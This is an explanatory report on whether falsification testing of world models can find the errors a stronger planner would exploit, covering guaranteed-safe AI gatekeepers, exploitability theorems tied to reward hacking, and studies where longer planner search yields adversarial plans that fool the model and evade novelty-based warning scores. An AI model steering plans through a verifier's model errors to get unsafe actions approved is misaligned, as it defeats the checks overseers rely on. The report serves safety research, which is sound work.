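# Whether testing a world model before deployment can find the errors a stronger planner would exploit

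## World models, planners and the search for errors

A world model is a mathematical description that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions. Engineers use world models for planning. A robot, for example, can try out thousands of movements inside the model and carry out only the one that looks best. Some AI safety researchers also want a computer to test an AI's plans against a world model before the AI is allowed to act. Both uses depend on the model correctly predicting the effects of the actions the AI chooses. Before relying on a model, its developers can run a falsification campaign, a bounded search for cases where the model is wrong. But the AI may later search the model harder than the campaign did, or in other places, and find errors that the campaign missed.

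### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme for checking plans this way. A guaranteed safe AI system combines the AI with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier is a program that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does.

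In the self-driving car example, the specification is a rulebook about lawful driving and avoiding harm. The world model covers the rest of the car, other road users, the road and the weather. The verifier has to show that the driving system follows the rulebook in the situations the model describes.

In their formal definition, π is the AI's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from what has happened so far, and m is the world model. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that number. Because the real world is not an input, even a flawless verifier will certify a dangerous policy if m wrongly predicts that the policy's effects will be safe.

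Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. ε has to hold for the steps that this particular AI takes. An error rate measured on ordinary driving does not bound the error rate for a system that chose its route by searching the model, because the search may lead it to the steps where the model is wrong.

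### Six levels of world model

The paper sorts world models into levels 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. It does not specify how much testing each level needs, but readers can work out most of that from the descriptions of the levels.

| Level | World model | Where errors still need testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions sit unstated in the training data and the code | Only the whole AI system can be put to the test |
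| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Everywhere, since nobody can read the model |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Almost everywhere, though developers can also check that it gives enough credence to models written by people |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Whatever the auditors overlooked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Initial and boundary conditions |
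| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nowhere |

Testing is the main way to find errors at levels 1 and 2. It is still needed at level 3, because an expert who audits the model by reading it could easily miss a wrong coefficient in an equation. At level 4, a proof replaces testing for the physical laws. But according to the paper, physics alone cannot establish whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe. One system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and much weaker ones of the people around it.

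### What counts as an error

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A model that makes one prediction is the special case where the set has one member, and "error" means something different for that model than for one that returns several distributions.

When a model predicts a single outcome, it is in error if the actual outcome differs from the prediction by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand. For example, the model might predict that a car will stop within 40 metres when it actually needs 52. Showing an error takes more work when the model predicts probabilities. If the model gives a skid a 1% chance, one skid doesn't show that the model is wrong, so the tester has to repeat the same situation and action until the observed frequency clearly differs from 1%.

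A model that permits a set of outcomes is wrong when the real outcome falls outside that set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such models for human behaviour, which nobody can predict both accurately and intelligibly. For example, the car's model might let a pedestrian move at any speed up to 3 metres per second. A pedestrian strolling or walking briskly is consistent with this model, but one sprinting at 6 metres per second refutes it.

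The verifier must show that a plan is safe for every behaviour the world model permits. As long as the true behaviour is among them, even a strong planner cannot get an unsafe plan approved by exploiting the model's vagueness. But the more behaviours the model permits, the fewer plans pass. A model that permits everything is never wrong, but almost no plan can be proved safe under it. Designers therefore exclude some behaviours to make the system useful, and each exclusion is a claim about the world that someone has to test.

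### How a planner searches

The planner is the deployed system that searches for actions or policies which the world model rates as good. Many planners use the cross-entropy method, which is a loop of sampling and selection. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives it in full:

1. Start with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over sequences of H actions.
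2. Draw N sequences from it.
3. Run each sequence through the world model one action at a time, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. Score the sequence by the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest scores, known as the elites.
5. Refit the Gaussian: its new mean is the average of the elites, and its new covariance is their spread around that average.
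6. Return to step 2. After I rounds, output the mean.

Planners typically search a modest number of candidates. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses 300 sequences per round, 10 elites and 15 rounds, so the planner evaluates 4,500 candidates. It then executes only the first action of the best one. Replanning after a few actions is common because, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeWorldModel*, each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate as the plan gets longer, and a new observation clears them.

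Nothing is tested in the real environment between steps 1 and 6. A sequence survives a round because the model predicts a good result from it, whether or not the prediction is true. If the model is too optimistic about some region of possible actions, sequences from that region score well, become elites and pull the next round's samples towards them. The planner may then choose a plan because the model is wrong about it, even though another plan would have done better in reality. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen without any intent on the planner's part.

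### How a falsifier searches

A falsifier is any person or program that searches for cases where the world model is wrong. Unlike the planner, it needs a reference, which is a trusted source of true outcomes such as physical trials or a more accurate simulator. The falsifier picks a situation and a course of action, gets the model's prediction, runs the same actions in the reference and compares the two outcomes. A disagreement beyond the tolerance is a counterexample. A program can reuse the cross-entropy method for this search by scoring each candidate on the size of the disagreement and keeping those with the largest disagreements as the elites.

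The falsifier's search takes more work per candidate than the planner's. Both run each candidate through the model once, but the falsifier must also run it on the reference, which may take an afternoon with a real robot.

The comparison is easy to make when a simulator serves as the reference, and *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) made it on a large scale. The study executed the action sequences that planners had considered using two released world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. One task was PointMaze, where the planner steers a ball to a goal. In 130 of 144 episodes, the last round of candidates from a small search with JEPA-WM contained a sequence that reached the goal when executed. The sequence that the model ranked first reached it in only 81. In the other 49, the model ranked a failing sequence above a successful one.

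Zhang and Li tested whether poor rankings of candidate plans came from the world model's predictions or from the way those predictions were scored. They ranked the same candidates again by the same distance to the goal, but measured it from the simulator's outcomes instead of the predicted ones. They report regret, which is how much worse the top choice is than the best one available, on a scale where a random pick scores 1 and a perfect pick 0. On PointMaze, regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so wrong predictions had caused most of it. On Push-T, a task of pushing a block into place, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because the distance measure was itself a poor guide. Someone who only counted failed plans would have attributed the failures on both tasks to the world model.

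On PointMaze, the regret was 0.39 for the first round of candidates, which the planner draws before any selection, and 0.61 for the last. Zhang and Li argue that candidates that survive several rounds resemble one another and differ mainly in ways the score distinguishes poorly. A falsifier that tests random actions would then underestimate the regret on the candidates the planner finally chooses from.

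More search can improve a planner's results even when the world model is imperfect. When Zhang and Li widened the search on Push-T from 5 rounds of 64 samples to 30 rounds of 300, success with a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4% with the same model. But Push-T is a small task where failure means only a missed goal, and an average success rate can rise while a rare, serious error goes unnoticed.

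### What an empty search leaves open

The claim that a model is accurate covers every situation and course of action in its scope, so one counterexample refutes it. A thousand tests without a counterexample show that the model was right in those thousand tests, but prove nothing about cases the search could not reach.

Nearly all cases go untested. Plans in Zhang and Li's experiments run for 30 steps. If each step offered only ten choices, there would be 10³⁰ possible plans, and a million tests would cover one in 10²⁴. A passed test is evidence about neighbouring cases only under some assumption, for instance that the model's errors change gradually or that future cases will resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the second assumption fails. A million miles without an intervention suggest that a self-driving car has a low failure rate, but that estimate may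 no longer hold once human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

A deployed planner can go beyond what the falsifier tested in two ways. It can have greater search strength, through more candidates, more rounds, longer plans, more computing power or better access to the model's internals. Or it can have a different action distribution, so that it often produces courses of action that the falsifier rarely or never tried. Neither requires a new AI system. For example, an operator can switch from Zhang and Li's small search to their large one by changing two settings. This increases the number of candidates about 28-fold, from 320 to 9,000, while the model and the report of the campaign that cleared it stay the same.

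Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT's release followed months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

### The same gap in a funded programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set up a programme to build systems of this kind. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the original plan, which centres on a "gatekeeper". Some AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change. Other AI models search for proofs while a training loop adjusts the autonomous system until the proofs succeed.

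According to a diagram in the thesis, the AI that helps build the world model is intended to be "limited to roughly human-level", while the proof search and the system being checked are "potentially strongly superhuman".

The limit makes sense because the thesis treats the world model as the root of trust for the whole certificate. People must therefore be able to understand the model, and nobody yet has grounds to trust a superhuman author. A small, simple program can check a proof from any source, but no such program can check that the model matches the world. For that, the plan relies on builders and auditors of roughly human ability to foresee errors that a far more capable system could find. The thesis includes red-teaming among their tools, although Dalrymple faults red-teaming of AI models for offering very little assurance outside the test coverage. Another tool is monitoring during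 operation, which can reveal that the model is wrong, but only once the system is running. In a later revision, Dalrymple aimed at world models of levels 2 to 4, all of which leave something to test.

Testing may still work despite this mismatch, because people of ordinary ability can state generous limits, such as a top speed that no pedestrian exceeds, and even a superhuman planner cannot get around a limit that is true. But people cannot set a limit on an effect they have not thought of, and I think this is the harder part of the problem.

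The programme has since changed course. In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), put the total budget at £59 million and offered £18 million to one organisation for the machine-learning work. ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and turned the programme towards the resilience of society, with cybersecurity first.

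Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that help people audit both by revealing counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The hope is that a small human team can steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. The agents would then produce far more work than the team, which adds to the existing gap in ability.

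## Whether an imperfect model can be free of exploitable errors

A tester who finds no errors in a world model can be less confident that none exist if the model was likely to contain them in the first place. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that one kind of error is almost always present. If a planner can adjust its policy freely, and the model does not rank all policies exactly as they rank in reality, then the model puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem covers every wrong ordering, however slight, so a tester also needs to know how large the errors can be and whether they affect safety.

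### Models that rank policies differently

The proof concerns worlds with finitely many states and actions. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state after each action, and each step earns a reward. The value J_T(π) is the expected sum of rewards when policy π runs in a world that follows T. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

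Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Let T be the world model and T′ the real world. A planner exploits an error in T when it switches from a policy π′ to a policy π that has a better predicted result but a worse real one. Two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies being considered in the same order, and a model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

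Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate this with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Each step in s₀ earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the first model, a₀ leads to s₀ with probability 0.7, 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the current state, while a₁ leads there with probability 0.1. Each policy in their figure chooses a₀ with the same probability in every state, and increasing that probability always raises the policy's value.

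A second model blends 70% of the first with 30% pure chance. It misplaces up to 14% of the probability at a step but still ranks all the policies in the figure correctly, so a tester who tried only those policies would find no inversion. With the published matrices, however, the ranking can reverse once the policy can vary by state. Suppose policy A takes a₀ in s₀ and a₁ elsewhere, while policy B takes a₁ in s₀, a₀ in s₂, and a₀ with probability 0.4 in s₁. The first model values B above A (2.81 to 2.68), but the blended model values A above B (3.00 to 2.93).

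### Why inversions are hard to avoid

The proof is simplest for non-stationary policies, which can depend on the past. Such a policy can pick one of two other policies at random at the start and follow it from then on. In any world, its value is the average of the two policies' values, weighted by the probability of picking each.

If the model and reality have no best policy in common, or no worst one, there is an inversion, meaning a pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Otherwise, we can rescale the values in both so that the shared worst policy scores 0 and the shared best scores 1. Suppose a third policy scores 0.3 in the model and 0.7 in reality. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 in both, so the model ranks it above the third policy although it is worse in reality. There is no inversion only if every policy has the same rescaled score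 in both, which makes the model and reality equivalent.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first used this argument in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In reward hacking, the planner optimises a flawed stand-in for the true reward, so two reward functions rank policies differently in the same world.

Stationary policies, which look only at the current state, need a different proof. A robot that tosses a coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right" ends up at one end of a hallway. A stationary policy can't depend on an earlier toss, so the robot has to toss again at every step, which leaves it wandering around the middle. Skalse and colleagues instead used the fact that value is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Those frequencies don't depend on the reward function, but they do depend on the transition model, because the same policy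 goes to different places under different models.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead compare gradients. The gradient of a policy's value is the direction in which small changes to the policy's action probabilities raise the value fastest. They consider any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it.

If the gradients of the predicted and real values point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises the predicted value and lowers the real one. Applying the change and its reverse gives two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If the gradients instead point the same way throughout the open set, they do so for all policies, because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The models are then equivalent.

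Every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models is therefore exploitable on such a set. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones does not prevent this, because both restricted sets still contain open sets.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that a model can have the largest possible transition error and still give every policy its exact value. For example, a model whose only error is that it always predicts the wrong wall colour would still value every policy correctly if colour never affected rewards or later events. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error can change which action looks best when two actions are nearly tied.

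### Finite sets of policies

The theorem does not cover a planner that chooses from a finite list of policies. The three-state example has eight deterministic policies, and the first model and the blended model rank all eight the same way.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies there is a safe proxy reward function, meaning one that ranks the policies somewhat differently from the true reward function but never reverses the order of any two. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, including an attic and a bedroom, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it ties some policies whose true rewards differ but never reverses their order. A proxy that counts only the attic is not safe, because it gives cleaning the attic alone a higher reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

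The general proof gradually changes the true reward function until it is about to reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. At that point the two policies are tied, and the changed reward function is a safe proxy for the true one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

They also show that the theorem has no counterpart for transition models. In their counterexample, one policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and a third earns the full reward in only one. Every possible transition model ranks these three policies identically, so no model can rank them differently from reality while avoiding inversions. This is harmless here because no model can misrank the three policies, but it rules out a general theorem that every finite list of policies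 has such a model.

Model errors can be exploitable even when the planner chooses from a list of only two policies. In another of their examples, the planner receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state that it can never leave and that gives no reward. In the model, action 0 is harmless and action 1 causes the fall with probability δ. In reality, the two actions are swapped. With a δ of 1% and an effective horizon of 100, the value under the model is 100 for "always 0" and about 50 for "always 1", and the true values are the reverse. The planner therefore picks "always 0" and loses about half the achievable value, even though the model's error at each step is small.

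If the list of policies is short, developers can run each one on the reference and compare the results directly. They can't do this for a planner with 10³⁰ possible plans.

### How large an inversion can be

A designer may not care about an inversion worth a hundredth of a point. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define two models as ε-exploitable if some pair of policies has

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > ε.

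Here ε is a tolerance on value, unlike the error rate ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation.

To bound these inversions, they use the simulation lemma, which limits how far the value of one policy can differ between two models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive its sharpest form. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any state and action, known as the total variation distance. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the remaining overlap between the predicted and true distributions over states survives, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Rewards from the overlapping part are the same in both worlds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, the values differ by at most

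B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ),

where h is the effective horizon. The older lemma in effect let the model misplace a further δ at every step, even after the total exceeded all the probability there was. For a δ of 1% and a horizon of 100, it gives a bound of 99, compared with about 50 for the new one. The example with the two swapped actions reaches the new bound exactly.

An ε-inversion requires the two policies' errors to add up to more than 2ε, which cannot happen if B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

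H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Up to that horizon, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. With a δ of 0.01 and an ε of 1, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11. A rougher rule, h < √(ε/δ), gives 10. For a horizon of 100 with the same ε, δ has to be about 0.0001.

The tolerance does not cap the planner's real loss at ε, because the definition requires a clear disagreement on both sides. At a horizon of 11, the model could overrate one policy by nearly 1 and underrate another by nearly 1. It could then rank the first slightly higher when the second is actually almost 2 better. Accordingly, Lobel and Parr bound the loss from planning in a wrong model at 2B.

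The safe horizon is also pessimistic for many models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random transition tables and found two exploitable alternatives to their three-state model. The first had a δ of 0.81 and a largest inversion of 0.66, well below the theorem's bound of about 8.8. The second had a smaller δ, 0.64, but a larger inversion, 4.35, against a bound of about 8.5, so the damage depends on where the errors lie as well as on their size.

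The formula is hard to use in practice because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, and the largest error a testing campaign finds is only a lower bound on it. If the largest error found is 0.01 but an undiscovered error of 0.04 exists, the horizon for an ε of 1 is 6, not the 11 calculated from the 0.01 error.

Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a number of trials sufficient to bound δ in a finite world. With three states and two actions, establishing a δ of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 41,000 trials of each action in each state, or about 250,000 in total. Doubling the horizon from 11 to 22 multiplies that by about nineteen. Total variation also works poorly in continuous worlds, where a model that predicts one exact position and is off by a millimetre has a δ of 1. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave such worlds to future work.

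For a learned model and a flexible planner, a testing campaign that found no inversions probably missed some. The testers may have tried too few policies, tried policies that were too similar, or set the tolerance too high. A tolerance of 1% per step, for example, would pass the model with the two swapped actions. But the gradient proof works with arbitrarily small changes, so the missed inversions may be too small to matter.

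### How often rankings fail in practice

Experiments with robots show that world models often rank ordinary policies well. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that its world model, which generates video of the results of a robot's actions, ranked eight policies in the same order as the reference simulator. A second video model misordered several of them and underestimated the success rates of the best three by 12 to 18 percentage points. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), another video model ranked eight policies accurately even though its predicted success rates were too low.

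The simulator in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) ranked two policies in the same order as the real robot did in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, picking up a cup, the policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on the real robot, but 37.5% and 73.75% of the time in the simulator. The real difference is small enough to be chance, but the simulated success rate for the second policy was more than twice the real one.

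A world model can make large errors and still rank policies correctly if the errors are similar across policies. If it underrates every policy by 10 points, the order doesn't change. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) derive a bound that depends on the difference between two policies' errors instead of their sum. They tested it on 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, running and walking. The rank correlations were 0.962 and 0.800, which means about 2% and 10% of policy pairs were in the wrong order.

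Such agreement may not extend to policies that a planner has optimised against the model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an artefact. When Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task further inside the fixed model, they measured inversion rates of 30% and 20%. One policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, however, predicted returns also fell, though by less than real returns, so the model mostly underestimated the damage and did not consistently predict an improvement.

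### Wrong rankings and unsafe plans

A wrong ranking doesn't necessarily violate a safety specification. Suppose a car's world model predicts that one route takes 12 minutes and another 13, when the second is actually faster. The planner picks the slower route, but if both routes are lawful and harm nobody, the car still meets the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that at some point there is nothing left to optimise. A planner that only has to meet a limit can stop once it does, whereas one that maximises an open-ended reward always has a reason to look for further improvements, including false ones. But if the first planner also pursues speed or profit within its limit, it still has a reason to search for plans that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

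A model can rank plans correctly and still underestimate their risks so much that unsafe plans pass a safety limit. Suppose it predicts collision risks of 0.1% and 0.2% for two plans whose true risks are 10% and 20%. The ranking is correct, but both dangerous plans would pass a 1% limit. Rank correlations alone would not reveal this error, so a tester concerned with safety has to look for plans whose predicted risk is below the limit but whose true risk is above it.

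### Models that permit too much

A model deliberately built to allow too many outcomes can support a sound proof even if it ranks policies badly. But it must capture all the relevant behaviours of the real system, as *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) requires.

Suppose that in the worst case the model permits, plan A has a 95% chance of being safe and plan B has a 92% chance, while their actual chances are 96% and 99%. The planner chooses A, although B is safer. But if the required chance of safety is 90%, either plan is acceptable.

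Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build a model of this kind for a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car estimates its position from camera images. The method has three steps:

1. Divide positions and speeds into small cells, and record how often each size of camera error occurs in each cell.
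2. Replace each observed frequency with a confidence interval, and let the car move to any cell in the range that its equations of motion give.
3. Have a program compute the lowest probability of meeting the specification over everything the intervals permit.

If the lowest probability is 1 − β and the intervals contain the true frequencies with confidence 1 − α, then with that same confidence the real car meets the specification with probability at least 1 − β, even if individual predictions are wrong.

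Separate intervals also permit combinations that never occur, so fewer safe plans pass. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) calls these combinations "spurious" distributions, and tighter models exclude some of them.

The proof holds only if the true frequencies lie within the intervals, so a falsifier should look for outcomes outside them. Peper and colleagues check this for a new environment by collecting fresh data and calculating, for each cell, the probability that the true frequencies still lie within the intervals. They summarise these probabilities by their median, because the lowest often reflects a lack of data. The median suits their car because its controller is fixed. But a planner that chooses its own route could spend most of its time in the cells below the median, including those with hardly any data.

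## Matching the planner's search strength

A learned world model almost certainly contains errors. A falsification campaign has to find the harmful ones before the planner does, so its search should be at least as strong as the planner's.

### Counting search strength

The simplest measure of search strength is the number of candidates a searcher tries. A planner that runs the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds of 300 sequences tries 9,000 candidates per plan. It runs a new search for each plan, so after 112 plans it has tried more than a million. Where a single bad plan could do serious harm, testers should compare the number of candidates they try with this running total, not with the number in one search.

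Two searches with the same number of candidates can still differ in strength. More rounds give a search more chances to build on earlier results, and longer plans let it cover more combinations of actions.

The strength of a search also depends on its access to the model's internals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access for attacks on language models. An attacker may see everything inside the model, only the scores it gives to possible outputs, or only the final output. With full access, a program can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change every action at once to improve the score. Without full access, it has to find a good direction by trial and error. The planner's operator has the whole world model and can give the planner full access, so an outside auditor who can only request predictions starts at a disadvantage.

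### An error in one plan out of 100,000

Suppose the model badly overrates 1 in 100,000 candidate plans. A falsifier that tries 10,000 plans at random misses all the overrated ones with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The test campaign would probably miss the error, but a planner that tries 1,000,000 plans has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it.

A falsifier with the same search budget as the planner can still miss an error that the planner finds. If each tries a million random plans, and one plan in a million triggers the error, the falsifier misses it 37% of the time and the planner finds it 63% of the time. The chance that the falsifier misses it and the planner then finds it is about 23%. Tripling the falsifier's budget cuts that chance to about 3%.

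A planner that finds an overrated plan is also likely to choose it. Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's ordinary errors follow another with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, error then makes up a fifth of the top plan's predicted value. More search still helps with errors like these. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 candidates raises the overrating from about 0.9 to 1.1, but it also raises the chosen plan's true value by about 0.9.

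Now suppose the model also overrates 1 plan in 100,000 by 10 points. Once the planner samples one of these plans, that plan outscores all the others, although its true value is usually mediocre.

| Candidates tried | Chance of sampling a badly overrated plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1.3 |

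More search improves the plans at first and then makes them worse. Testing the planner with 100 candidates and then with 10,000 would show only the improvement.

### What guidance changes

These percentages assume random sampling. A guided search uses the results of earlier candidates to choose later ones, so it can reach a rare error much sooner. In an idealised cross-entropy search, each round narrows the next one to the best tenth of the plans. Five rounds of 300 candidates would narrow the search to the best 1 in 100,000 plans. That takes 1,500 candidates, whereas a random search needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one plan that good.

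Real searches narrow less neatly, and to reach an error they need a series of plans with fairly good scores leading to it. If the plans around the error score poorly, their scores don't guide the search toward it, and the search may move away.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) compares guided searches with random testing for finding situations in which trained AI agents fail. One guided method learned from experience which situations were most likely to cause a failure and concentrated the tests there. Guided searches found failures within minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. One set of agents matched human performance on average at finding a goal in a maze. Random sampling almost never produced a maze in which these agents usually failed, but a guided search found some, including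 surprisingly simple ones.

A falsifier that tries 10,000 random plans has therefore not matched a planner that tries 9,000 guided ones, even though its count is higher.

### Longer searches that made plans worse

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens to a plan as the planner keeps searching. They began with two released world models. They tested DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door between two rooms. They tested LeWM, the model from *LeWorldModel*, on a similar task called TwoRoom and on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. Wall had 148 problems and the other two tasks had 200 each, all with a starting point and a goal.

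The planner used the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 action sequences per round and refitting its distribution to the best 30. Each plan had 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the model predicted one state per block. After each of the 30 rounds, Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in the simulator from the start. They could then compare the plan's predicted final distance from the goal with the true distance.

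On Wall, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost, which should be lower for better plans, kept falling even as fewer plans succeeded. On Cube, success fell from a peak of 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom from 80% to 77%.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. Their "adversarial rate" is the share of problems solved in at least one round that the planner's final plan fails to solve. On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. They could compare the costs of the successful and failing plans in 61 of those cases, and the model gave the failing plan the lower cost every time.

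They also ran 50 candidates from a single round in the simulator. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors.

The study then covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a planner that averages sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost.

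| Task | World model | Planner | Problems lost by the final plan, out of those solved in some round | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 25 of 152 | 16% |
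| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| Push-T | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, so a long search doesn't always do much harm. The low rates on Push-T fit Zhang and Li's finding that a wider search raised success on that task. But the same model can do well on one task and badly on another, as DINO-WM did on PointMaze and Wall, so testing a model on a single task isn't enough to clear it for others.

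Adding candidates to each round had a different effect from adding rounds. On Wall, tripling the candidates per round, for 27,000 in total, raised the final success rate from 39% to 45%. Doubling the rounds instead, for 18,000 in total, lowered it from 39% to 28%. On Cube, tripling the candidates lowered success from 64% to 59%, while doubling the rounds left it unchanged. Readers can't see this difference in a campaign report that gives only the total number of candidates.

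Stopping early would have helped on Wall, but no single stopping point would have worked for every problem. The planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but only about 83 of them in its best round.

Replanning can also hide the problem. On Wall, the released evaluation stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again, and 88% of problems were solved by the second plan. That result is less reassuring for a system whose first mistake may be irreversible than for an agent that can walk back from the wrong side of a wall.

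The test needs fairly few executions, 30 per problem, although the planner considers 9,000 candidates. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems. Ten combinations had a separate set of about this many problems, and that set sorted the planners into the same two groups.

### Why warning scores and action limits fell short

To see whether adversarial plans can be recognised without executing them, Tian and colleagues tried several warning scores on plans for problems that the planner had already solved. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that the score is higher for a randomly chosen failing plan than for a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

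| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Scores based on the planned actions, such as the size of the largest action, did little better, reaching at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube.

The novelty scores measure how much a prediction differs from the training data. But the planner selects plans that the model predicts will end at the goal, and the goal is an ordinary place. The predicted end was as close to the training data as a real image would be for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube.

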